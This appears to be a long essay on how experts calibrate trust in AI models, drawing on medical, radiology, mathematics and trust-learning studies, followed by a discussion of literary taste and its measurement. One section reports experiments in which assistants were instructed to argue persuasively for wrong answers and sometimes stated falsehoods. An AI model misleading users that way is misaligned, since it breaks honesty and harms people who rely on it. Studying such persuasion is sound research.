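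Higher scores on written cases may also do little for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a language model's help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the model, but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no difference. Failures were rare in both groups, so the model had few to prevent.

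### The Munich brain-scan study

Experts may also gain little from a model because they have little room to improve. In a Technical University of Munich study published in *Radiology* in May 2026, 12 doctors described 40 difficult brain MRI scans in writing and listed up to three diagnoses for each. They could then revise their lists after seeing what GPT-4.1 suggested from their descriptions. The researchers also gave the descriptions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. AuntMinnie reports the share of cases in which the list included the correct diagnosis.

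| Doctors | Alone | With GPT-4.1 | Gain, in percentage points | The three models, using these doctors' descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% | 19.4 | 63.2–67.1% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% | 14.7 | 71.8–77.6% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% | 4.4 | 78.8–83.8% |

The neuroradiologists gained least from the models, and their gain was not statistically significant. But according to *LLM Support in Brain MRI Shows an Expertise Paradox*, independent experts rated the descriptions that neuroradiologists gave the models as the most correct and complete.

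These results are weak evidence that the neuroradiologists trusted the model too little. They were already about as accurate as the models, so they had reason to give the advice much less weight than the residents did. Even so, they removed about a quarter of their errors, compared with a little over a third for both groups of residents. They ended up more accurate than all three models, while the residents ended up roughly as accurate as the models that used their descriptions. But there were only four neuroradiologists, and their whole gain was about seven readings out of 160. There was probably some underreliance, since some readers rejected correct suggestions and fewer gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

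### When the model knows more than its judge

As models improve, an expert's disagreement becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose an expert answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a model answers 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. In 100 questions, they will disagree on about 23. The model will be right on 19 of these and the expert on 4. An expert who overruled the model at every disagreement would lower accuracy from 95% to 80%. The same problem arises when companies use experts' preferences to train models, since an expert may mark down an answer that is better than their own.

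To improve on such a model, the expert has to find the four disagreements where the model is wrong. A specific reason for disagreeing, such as a fact the model didn't have or a step in its reasoning that fails a test, is a better guide than feeling sure, since the expert may have felt just as sure about the other 19.

Experts can also make mistakes when they combine their judgement with a model's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the predictions of an older image classifier. The classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, because confident predictions improved it while uncertain ones reduced it.

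The researchers conclude that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 60%, and an AI that has picked up the same shadow also says 60%. If these were independent pieces of evidence, the odds would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. But both estimates rest on the same shadow, so the radiologist should stay at 60%. In the researchers' model, underweighting the AI only loses some of its benefit, while counting the same evidence twice can leave the radiologist worse off than with no AI.

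They therefore recommend sending most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for a similar separation of roles in an editorial that RSNA (2025) publicised. If radiologists stopped making these mistakes and combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would be worth giving to both together.

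In mathematics, a computer can verify a proof even when the person judging it can't follow all of it. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the company's model Claude produced a complete proof of the theorem in about eleven days in August 2026, using only Lean's three standard axioms.

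A larger case is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The human proof takes up 10,000 to 15,000 pages in about 500 articles, so mathematicians had to take much of it on trust from one another. In *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues thank 18 mathematicians for reporting errors in the books that set out a revised proof. One participant in a Lean community (2024) forum discussion thought it would be hopeless for people to formalise so long a proof and suggested it as a challenge for AI.

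Axiom Math announced in October 2026 that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had formalized the theorem in 24 days. According to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The experts had been right to believe the theorem, but they had accepted some faulty steps in its proof. A mathematician who now trusted the published articles over the formal proof because people wrote the articles would be trusting the less reliable source.

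Experts still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. If a definition contained a mistake, the computer would correctly verify a different theorem. A program also can't determine whether a proof is worth having, so experts have to judge whether the result is important and whether the proof is clear enough to learn from. A correct proof can be tedious or impossible to follow.

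Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, but in many cases laboratory reports and later events show who was right. If a model proved right in 15 of 20 disagreements with a doctor, the doctor would have good reason to defer to it more often, at least on similar cases.

### Good reasons for caution

Experts sometimes reject a model's advice for reasons unrelated to its average accuracy, such as liability. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, most of the trainee general practitioners interviewed in Germany said that responsibility for a decision stays with the physician. As an invented example, suppose a model is right in 70% of its disagreements with a doctor, but a hospital punishes a mistake three times as severely if the doctor got it from a machine. The expected penalty is then 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for accepting the advice and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for rejecting it. The doctor is safer rejecting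 the advice, even though accepting it would be better for the patient. Better calibration wouldn't solve this, because the doctor may already know that the model is usually right.

Missing context is a stronger reason to discount a model's advice, because it affects whether the advice is right for the patient. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues became more accurate when they received the patient's history, which the classifier had not used. An expert who has relevant information the model lacks should discount its answer, or add the information and ask again. Adding it is easy with a language model, unless privacy rules forbid it or the expert can't put the observation into words.

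Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that a model's accuracy across a population can't make its answer certain for one patient. They describe a test on a single brain scan in which one of five models mistook a stroke caused by a blockage for a bleed and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. The two conditions need very different treatment, so the error could have been catastrophic. But doctors can't offer certainty either, and one scan can't show whether models make such errors more often than doctors do. The argument is most convincing for patients unlike those in a model's training data, because the model's usual accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will do on them.

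Finally, experts need practice. After the endoscopists in Poland began using AI, they found fewer growths without it than they had before. Toma and Yusupov warn that automating routine cases would leave doctors with only the hardest ones while their skills decline. A hospital could have doctors handle some cases without AI, preferably ones in which a colleague would catch a mistake. But the need for practice is a poor reason to discount the model's advice when it is available, because a doctor who answers before seeing the advice has already practised and gains no more skill by ignoring it.

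## How trust is learned and carried from one subject to another

A doctor who uses a model every day already has an opinion of it when reading each new answer. Using that answer then leads the doctor to trust the model a little more or less, whether or not the doctor finds out if the answer was right.

A count of right and wrong answers roughly models this learning. Suppose a new user is as trusting as someone who has seen nine right answers and one wrong one, so they expect 10% of answers to be wrong. If the next answer is right, the expected error rate falls to 1/11, or 9%, and if it is wrong, the rate rises to 2/11, or 18%. The wrong answer shifts this user's expectation nine times as far as the right one because they expected a right answer.

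If the user never learns whether an answer was right, the count should stay the same. But people can easily count an answer as right because nothing seemed to go wrong. After ten such answers, this user would expect an error rate of only 1/20, or 5%, even if three of the ten were wrong. Bad outcomes can also mislead, as when the man who ate sodium bromide became ill but blamed his neighbour.

### What people learn from a model's record

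In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested how much people learn from an assistant's record. Participants in four experiments answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants received the right answer as feedback after each conversation.

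The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Participant's view of the fifth question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, feedback | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
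| 3, feedback | Sure and correct | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | Sure and correct | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, feedback, GPT-5 | Sure, correct or not | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, feedback, human adviser | Sure, correct or not | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment is the best test of feedback because the researchers chose at random who received it. Participants who received feedback followed the assistant that had always been right far more often than the one that had always been wrong. Those without feedback followed the always-wrong assistant slightly more often, but chance could easily explain that difference. The table leaves out a group that saw only a one-line hint.

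But on the fifth question of that experiment, the assistant argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who followed it made a mistake. This was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. A good record is a sound reason to trust an assistant, but not to give up an answer one is almost certain of. Feedback protected people from the bad assistant, but it also seems to have made them more vulnerable to the good assistant's first error, which persuaded 67% of them compared with 38% of those without feedback.

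Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their fourth experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of its disagreements on the first question, before it had any track record, and the planned comparison showed no significant rise after that. But GPT-5 argued for the right answer more often on the first question than on the last, which probably made the first easier to win. The researchers later added a fairer comparison, in which its win rate rose from 74% to 90% after a perfect record. People apparently do gain some trust from experience, but they start with so much that they have little left to gain.

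Human advisers gained almost nothing from a perfect record. The researchers suggest that people may expect machines to be more consistent, so a machine's past accuracy seems a better guide to its future accuracy. The human advisers also often knew little about the questions, and a poor explanation may have undermined even a right answer.

People without feedback noticed some errors. In the third experiment, participants sided with the assistant in 81% of early disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Yet those who had resisted its false arguments were no more suspicious of it later. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

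Even when participants received feedback, distrust didn't always change their behaviour. In the first experiment, they rated the assistant that was never right at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still adopted its answer to the last question. They were unsure of their own answers and may have felt they had nothing better to go on. But an adviser that is always wrong about two-option questions is very useful, since one can pick the other option.

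These assistants were instructed to mislead, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. Ordinary errors may be less persuasive, and people may be more careful when their money or health depends on the answer. But people also get much worse feedback in ordinary use than they did in the experiments. For example, a job applicant who follows a chatbot's advice and gets no interview can't tell whether the advice was the reason.

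### Expertise as a private source of feedback

An expert can get some feedback without waiting for an outcome, by comparing a model's answers with their own. This comparison was useless in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Participants had answered two of the first four questions correctly and two wrongly, all with high confidence. An assistant that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with them on two questions and disagreed on two, so participants could not use their own answers to tell the two apart.

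Experts are right more often than this, so agreement with them is informative. Suppose a person answers a share r of yes-or-no questions correctly, a model answers a share a correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a)

A person who is guessing has an r of 0.5 and agrees with the model on 50% of questions, however good the model is. For the expert in the previous section, who was right 80% of the time, agreement is 0.2 + 0.6 × a. That expert agreed with the 95% accurate model on 77% of questions, but would agree with a guessing model on only 50%. They would probably notice the difference after a few dozen questions.

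An expert who counted every disagreement as the better model's error would put its accuracy at 77% instead of 95%. Correcting for the expert's own errors gives (0.77 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.95. Mistakes that the expert and the model share raise the estimate, because the expert counts them as right answers.

In their exit survey, Jones and colleagues also asked participants to rate their expertise in physics, logic and probability. People with higher ratings answered more questions correctly but were no better at resisting the assistant. This is a weak test of real expertise, since only 3% of the ratings were "advanced" and the questions were deliberately tricky. Participants' average accuracy in the first experiment was 49%, about the same as guessing.

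Being sure of the right answer to a particular question did help people resist the assistant. The researchers estimate that among people who were initially right, it persuaded 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people who were initially wrong, the figures were 83% and 77%. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also somewhat harder to persuade.

### First impressions

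Experts can notice a model's errors early, and those errors may affect their trust long afterwards. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested this with pictures of insects and spiders. They analysed results from 111 people, some of them novices and others with at least a year of university courses in entomology, the study of insects. Participants reviewed 40 pictures, each with a name supposedly given by an AI and a highlighted area to explain the name. Nineteen of the names were right and 21 were wrong. Half the participants saw all the right names first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first.

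Novices' trust didn't depend significantly on whether they saw the system's right or wrong names first, and they overestimated its accuracy either way. The order strongly affected experienced participants' trust. Those who saw the right names first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Trust began low among those who saw the wrong names first and rose only slightly, although the last 19 names were all correct. One of them noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier mistakes "were too scandalous".

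Some of the difference in trust during the task was reasonable, because halfway through, a person keeping a perfect count would have put the system's accuracy at 95% in one order and zero in the other. By the end, both counts would have been 47.5%, but experienced participants' final estimates still depended on the order. Their knowledge let them see the errors but didn't ensure that they weighed early and late evidence equally.

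The kind of error also affects trust. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people lowered their estimate of a system's accuracy more after an error on an easy task than after one on a hard task. An entomologist might forgive a model for confusing two similar butterflies, but not for a mistake that a first-year student would avoid.

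Participants in the insect study had to keep reviewing pictures after they had lost trust. Outside an experiment, they could have stopped using the system and never seen it improve. People who trust a model too much keep using it and may notice errors that correct their view, while someone who has given up on it gets no new evidence. This is a particular problem with language models, because an expert who gave up on one in 2023 was judging a much weaker system than today's. Nourani and colleagues suggest showing new users examples of both right and wrong outputs, though they didn't test this.

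### Gell-Mann amnesia

People may also fail to apply what they learn about a source in their own field to its work in other fields. For example, a reader notices the errors in a newspaper's coverage of a subject they know well, then trusts the same newspaper on other subjects. The novelist Michael Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect because he had discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann.

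The idea has since spread to language models, mostly through informal writing such as Nielsen's blog post *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*. The newsletter writer ephektikoi argues in *Understanding the World* that polished language hides a model's errors from readers who don't know the subject. These pieces explain why the effect is plausible but don't measure it.

Whether such trust is a mistake depends on how closely errors in one field are related to errors in another. Take the user whose initial trust is worth nine right answers and one wrong. They check ten answers in their own field and find three errors. Let k be the weight that this evidence deserves in another field, from 0 if the two fields are unrelated to 1 if they share one error rate. In the other field the user should expect an error rate of

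(1 + 3k) / (10 + 10k)

The table also shows the expected loss from not checking an answer in the other field, if a wrong answer costs $100.

| How the fields are related | k | Expected error rate in the other field | Expected loss from not checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share one error rate | 1 | 4/20 = 20% | $20.00 |
| The evidence counts half | 0.5 | 2.5/15 = about 17% | $16.70 |
| They are unrelated | 0 | 1/10 = 10% | $10.00 |

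If a reliable check costs $15, the user should check in the first two cases but not in the third. Gell-Mann amnesia means acting as if k were 0 when it is higher. Using a single weight is a shortcut that suits small samples, because with thousands of answers from the user's own field, any k above 0 would bring the two expected rates close together even if the fields differed.

A small change in trust doesn't prove that someone has forgotten the errors. If the user's initial trust were equivalent to having seen 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, the same three errors in ten answers would raise the expected error rate only from 10% to 13/110, or about 12%, even if the model's error rate were the same across the fields. Someone who has used a model for a long time and checked its answers well should lose only a little trust after one short run of errors.

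The value of k may be higher for a language model than for a newspaper. A newspaper's science and politics reporters are different people, though they may share editors and deadlines. A chatbot usually answers questions on both subjects with the same model, so a fault such as inventing plausible citations could appear in either. But the model may have been trained on far more text about one subject than the other, which would make its error rates differ.

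### What people carry over

A direct test of Gell-Mann amnesia would randomly assign experts to see either a model's errors in their own field or only right answers, then measure how often each group adopted right and wrong answers in a field they didn't know. Two studies come fairly close, but neither selected experts and tested them this way.

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* that people expected an AI that was good at one subject to be good at others, even after evidence to the contrary. In their study, 203 participants answered sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a teammate, either a person or an AI. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points on average, and another person to beat them by 0.8. They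 also expected the AI's ability to vary less between subjects than a person's.

Other evidence suggests that people infer very little about a model's other answers from a single one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected almost 19,000 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimates.

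The researchers used the judgements to train a program that predicts when people will revise their expectations. For random pairs, the average predicted probability of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The counting example has a similar asymmetry, because an error is more surprising to someone who expects right answers. The predictions also depended on the subjects. The program predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change expectations about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to change expectations about arithmetic.

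These results may differ because participants in the trivia study estimated scores for whole sets of questions, perhaps from a general impression of AI, while those in the other study had only one new answer to judge. When judging a single answer, people seem to look for a specific connection between the questions. An expert who finds an error about kidney disease might therefore become more cautious about the model's answers on heart disease but not on tax law. This fits Gell-Mann amnesia, but it would also be sensible for someone who believed that medicine and tax law had little in common.

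Many people also report that errors didn't change their trust. In the survey *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said their trust was unchanged after experiences with hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Another 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some participants may already have expected errors, and only 3% explicitly expressed unrestricted trust, so unchanged trust isn't necessarily Gell-Mann amnesia. One participant described the opposite, saying they would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in areas where they had no knowledge.

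### Harder questions at home and uneven abilities

Experts also have a good reason to trust a model more outside their own field, because they usually ask it harder questions within their field. Suppose a model gets 10% of basic questions and 40% of specialist questions wrong in every field. A tax lawyer who asks two specialist questions about tax for each basic one would see an error rate of (10% + 40% + 40%) / 3 = 30%. If the same lawyer asks only basic questions about medicine, the error rate there would be 10%. The lawyer would then be right to trust the model's answers more on medicine, even though the model is equally good in both fields.

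The weakness in this argument is that a novice may not know which questions are basic. Asking what can replace chloride sounds simple, but a safe answer depends on what the replacement is for. The lawyer could instead ask the model the tax questions a layperson would ask, in a layperson's words. Errors on those questions would be a better guide to the medical answers than errors on specialist ones.

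Models are also good at some tasks and poor at others that look similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues popularised the name "jagged technological frontier" for this in a 2023 working paper on AI and knowledge workers. For example, Vafa and colleagues found that Llama 2, an older model, could track the positions of football players through a series of swaps but failed on an almost identical problem. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got basic arithmetic wrong. After seeing its correct answers, people raised their expectations for the questions it failed.

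As a result, a more capable model can give its users more wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user might trust the first model only with arithmetic and always get right answers. The second model's success with multivariable calculus might lead the user to trust it with all three subjects. If they then ask the same number of questions about each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

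The researchers found a hint of this problem in real models. They scored eight models on how well the expectations their program predicted people would have matched what the models could do. GPT-4 scored highest when wrongly expecting success counted as no worse than wrongly expecting failure. It scored lowest when wrongly expecting success counted as 99 times as bad, though its score of 0.379 was close to the best model's 0.392. All eight models are now old, and people's expectations have probably changed too.

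Newer models are still uneven, though the weak spots have moved. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* quotes the researcher Oppenheimer, who expected a chatbot asked for the population of London to look it up and give a perfect answer with the right confidence. The chatbots judged their own performance much less well when they predicted Academy Award winners or identified hand-drawn pictures. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 made false statements in under 5% of conversations in which it argued for a right answer. But 11 of the 23 conversations with false statements were about the same question, whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. In one, GPT-5 gave Mount Everest nearly four times its correct height on the shrunken Earth.

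When errors cluster like this, an average error rate is a poor guide to whether the next answer is right. A model's errors and successes in one field also become weaker evidence about its answers in another. A mathematician who has watched a model prove a hard theorem has learned little about whether it can correctly state this year's guidelines for treating high blood pressure. Carrying that good impression over to medicine could do as much harm as forgetting a bad one, and the mathematician would have less reason to suspect the mistake.

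## What taste is and how it can be measured

An expert can show that a date in a model's answer is wrong by giving the correct one, but an editor can't offer equally definite evidence that an accurate answer is badly written. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such an editor knows anything that other readers don't.

Suppose a magazine asks a language model for two openings to an article about an island that people reach by a road across the sands. It produces these:

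> The island is not just a place. It is a promise the sea keeps twice a day. As the water rises, the road slips away, and with it the noise of modern life, leaving behind something timeless, something quiet, something true.

> The road to the island floods twice a day. A board beside it gives the safe times, and every year a few drivers decide they know better. They leave their cars in the water and wait in a wooden hut on stilts for the lifeboat.

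Both openings are grammatical and free of factual errors. Many editors would choose the lifeboat opening over the promise opening, but it is less clear what kind of judgement they would be making.

### Taste as trained perception

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume argued that beauty is a feeling in the reader, not a property of the text, but that some readers' feelings deserve more weight than others'. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume thought good taste includes this ability to notice small qualities mixed in with others. He thought a good judge also needs sound sense, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice, and that the joint verdict of such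 judges is the standard of taste.

A judge like this would probably choose the lifeboat opening. They have met "not just this, but that" so often that it has lost its force. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* calls this device great in moderation, but says AI overuses it until practised readers tire of it. Hume had already described a florid beauty that pleases at first and "soon palls upon the taste". Comparison also helps the judge see that the promise opening would suit a monastery or a mountain hut with a few words changed, while the drivers and the hut on stilts are specific to this road.

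Freedom from prejudice means not marking a paragraph down because a model wrote it, which is a reason to hide from judges who or what wrote the text. Sound sense includes asking what the writing is for, since the opening that makes a promise might work better in a spa brochure.

The usual objection is that Hume argues in a circle, because he defines good writing as what good judges approve and good judges as the people who approve good writing. He can avoid the circle by identifying good judges through traits such as practice and comparison. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, many recent interpreters see a further problem. Deciding whether a judge's perception is delicate enough, and whether they have compared the right works, seems to require taste too.

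Hume replies that these are questions of fact, which people can dispute with evidence like any others. Some are easy to test. If an editor calls the promise opening formulaic, a colleague can collect a hundred openings by the same model and count how many use the same construction. A high count would prove the editor right, as the key proved the wine tasters right, but it wouldn't show that using a formula is a fault. To decide that, Hume relies on what continues to please people across centuries and countries, and a paragraph written last week is too new for that test.

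He also accepts that good judges may differ without either being at fault. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some people simply like ornament more than others do. So ornateness alone is not a fair reason to criticize the promise opening.

### Taste as a marker of class

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu studied French tastes in *Distinction* (1979). Nguyen, in *Why We Like Things*, summarises its argument as the claim that social class determines what people like. In this account, people who learn the styles and codes of the elite acquire cultural capital, which they can use to rise in society. Bourdieu used the term *habitus* for the habits of perception that people absorb from their social surroundings.

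On this account, an editor who prefers the lifeboat opening may have learned from university teachers and expensive magazines that educated people admire restraint. Choosing that opening shows that the editor is one of them. The account also explains why ornate prose might lose status now. When anyone can get it for free, admiring it no longer sets people apart, so they have a reason to admire something else.

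If Hume is right, the preference for the lifeboat opening should grow with how much and how widely people have read, whatever their background. Bourdieu would expect it to follow class and schooling, even among people who are equally well-read. The two explanations are hard to separate because people from wealthier families tend to have more time to read and more books.

The main weakness of Bourdieu's account is that where a preference comes from doesn't determine whether there are good reasons for it. Someone who learned arithmetic at an expensive school can still add correctly. Nguyen also finds the account too cynical about personal history, and gives the example of always ordering cardamom pastries because a former girlfriend used to bake them.

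A defender of Bourdieu can answer that a tendency across a population allows for many individual exceptions, such as the pastries. The girlfriend also introduced Nguyen to much of her music, and Nguyen had admired her partly for knowing the right people and places, so social class played some part even in this private history. The comparison with arithmetic is also weaker than it looks, because paragraphs have no equivalent of checking a sum, which anyone can do without knowing where the person who worked it out went to school.

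### Taste as preference

Many people would say that the editor and the sociologist have nothing to explain. Hume describes their view before opposing it. On this view, a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand readers can feel differently about the same work and all be right. An editor who dislikes the promise opening is then only reporting a dislike, not showing that a reader who enjoys it is mistaken.

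Hume objects that nobody really believes all tastes are equal when two works differ greatly in quality. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor 17th-century poet, level with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a pond was as big as the ocean. The investor Paul Graham (2021) also argues that denying that good taste exists leads to obviously false conclusions. For instance, if no piece of writing could be better than another, nobody could get better at writing.

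A defender of the preference view can reply that nearly everyone prefers Milton because people are alike, and that writers improve by pleasing more of the readers they care about. Neither fact requires a standard independent of readers' preferences. This reply is most convincing for works of similar quality, where Hume concedes that it seems natural to treat tastes as equal.

If taste were purely a private preference, people would have little to discuss, yet they argue about it and sometimes change their minds. A reader who liked an opening that makes a promise may like it less after a friend points out that it would fit almost anywhere. Nguyen draws on Hannah Arendt, who took from Kant the idea that a judgement of taste can't compel agreement but can try to win it. Still, advertising changes preferences too, so a change of mind isn't proof that someone has noticed a real fault.

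### Consensual assessment

Psychologists can measure whether people who judge separately reach the same verdicts. In 1982 Teresa Amabile published the consensual assessment technique, which researchers now use widely to score creative work. They recruit people who know the field, such as artists for collages or experienced writers, editors and teachers for stories. Each judge scores every piece by their own idea of creativity, without discussing it with the researchers or the other judges. The researchers then check how consistent the scores are and average them. They can do this without defining creativity or answering the philosophical question.

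It measures creativity rather than quality in general, and judges score creativity differently from technical skill or neatness, for example. This matters because people use "taste" for several things at once, including sensory delight and novelty, as Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Everyone On Taste* points out. Two editors asked which opening is "better" might disagree only because one was thinking of pleasure and the other of originality.

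Expert panels usually score above 0.70 on coefficient alpha, a measure of consistency whose maximum is 1, and often above 0.90. But alpha describes the panel's average, and it rises with the number of judges. If the typical correlation between two judges is r and there are k judges,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten judges whose scores correlate with each other at only 0.3 would have an alpha of 3/3.7 = 0.81. So a panel can be reliable even when any two of its members often disagree.

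Non-experts are a less certain substitute for experts. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) found that experts tended to agree with each other when scoring poems, as did non-experts, but the two groups gave different scores. When some of the same researchers studied short stories by students, experts and novices gave similar scores on average, with a correlation of 0.71, but the experts were much more consistent. In another study, gifted young writers gave scores that closely matched the experts', which suggests that some practice brings people closer to the expert view.

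Noise may explain part of the gap between experts and novices on the stories. If the experts' average had a reliability of 0.9 and the novices' average 0.7 (both figures are invented), the correlation between them would be only about √(0.9 × 0.7) = 0.79 even if both groups shared the same standard. That is not far above the observed 0.71. Averaging over more novices would reduce this noise, but it would not close the gap if novices reliably liked different things, as seems to have happened with the poems.

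### Cohen's kappa

Many studies of AI writing ask for a choice between two texts instead of a score. Two people who chose by tossing coins would still agree half the time, so a raw agreement rate looks better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two editors make the same choice in 70 of 100 pairs, and chance alone would give 50, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. Their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

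Chance agreement isn't always 50%. Suppose a person wrote one text in each pair, and each editor picks that text 80% of the time. If their choices were otherwise unrelated, the editors would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. The same 70 agreements would then give a kappa of 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06. Interpreting a kappa for trained writers who compared human and AI prose therefore requires knowing how often they chose each kind of text.

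A correlation between scores can be converted to a kappa for comparison. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.71 means that the experts and novices would put two randomly chosen stories in the same order about 75% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.5.

### Why agreement is not enough

If judges' tastes were unrelated, kappa would be close to 0. A kappa well above 0 is therefore evidence that the judges share a standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is good. Suppose one opening in each pair really is better, and two editors choose independently. By the agreement formula in the previous section, they would agree on about 70% of pairs if each picked the better opening 82% of the time, and just as often if each picked it only 18% of the time.

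Shared training could easily produce such a shared mistake. Nguyen describes the editor Gordon Lish, who cut most of Raymond Carver's stories to half their intended length and also taught fiction. The critic Sven Birkerts complained that Lish's followers almost all wrote slight, fragmented work. A panel of those followers might agree strongly on the lifeboat opening because Lish had taught them all to like spare prose.

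Agreement between judges who trained in different countries and traditions would be better evidence, as a small version of Hume's test of time and place. Researchers could also give novices a wide range of reading, without telling them what experts think of it, and see whether the novices' choices move towards the experts'. If they did, it would be less likely that the experts agree because they were taught the same fashion.

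Experts can also agree in rejecting something good. Rao, in *The Taste Essay*, reserves the word "taste" for pioneers, who understand what the connoisseurs around them want and deliberately choose something else. Consensual assessment would give these pioneers low scores. Rao's definition is difficult to apply because it's hard to tell a pioneer from someone who is merely wrong until other people begin to follow.

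### The 2026 argument in the technology industry

In February 2026 Graham posted that taste would become even more important in the age of AI, because when anyone can make anything, the choice of what to make sets people apart. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, wrote that "taste is a new core skill". The Star's *Is taste the one thing AI can’t replace?* (2026) also quotes the developer Shawn Wang, who says that people should not make most of the things they can now easily make. For Wang, taste is a person's judgement in choosing among a machine's many outputs.

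A simple calculation shows when this would be true. Suppose a model writes several drafts whose quality follows a bell curve, and a person picks the one they like best. The expected gain over an average draft depends on the number of drafts and on the correlation between the person's liking and the real quality. The table gives this gain in standard deviations of quality.

| Drafts | Chooser with a correlation of 0.4 | Chooser with a correlation of 0.8 | Advantage of better taste |
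|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.01 | 1.00 |

Taste becomes more valuable as drafts become easier to produce, as Graham and Brockman expect, but slowly. Going from 10 drafts to 100 raises the advantage of taste by only about 63%. If the model also improved so that its drafts varied half as much, the advantage with 100 drafts would fall to 0.50, less than it was with 10 of the more varied drafts.

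The model also assumes that drafts have a real quality for the chooser to detect. If taste is only preference, everyone picks their own favourite perfectly and nobody is more skilled than anyone else. Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, gives a definition that avoids this problem in the same article, which The Star republished from The New York Times. He believes that taste in product design is about anticipating what people want. To test this, researchers could ask people who had scored high or low on agreement with an expert panel to choose from the same AI drafts, then ask readers which selections they preferred, without telling them who had chosen what.

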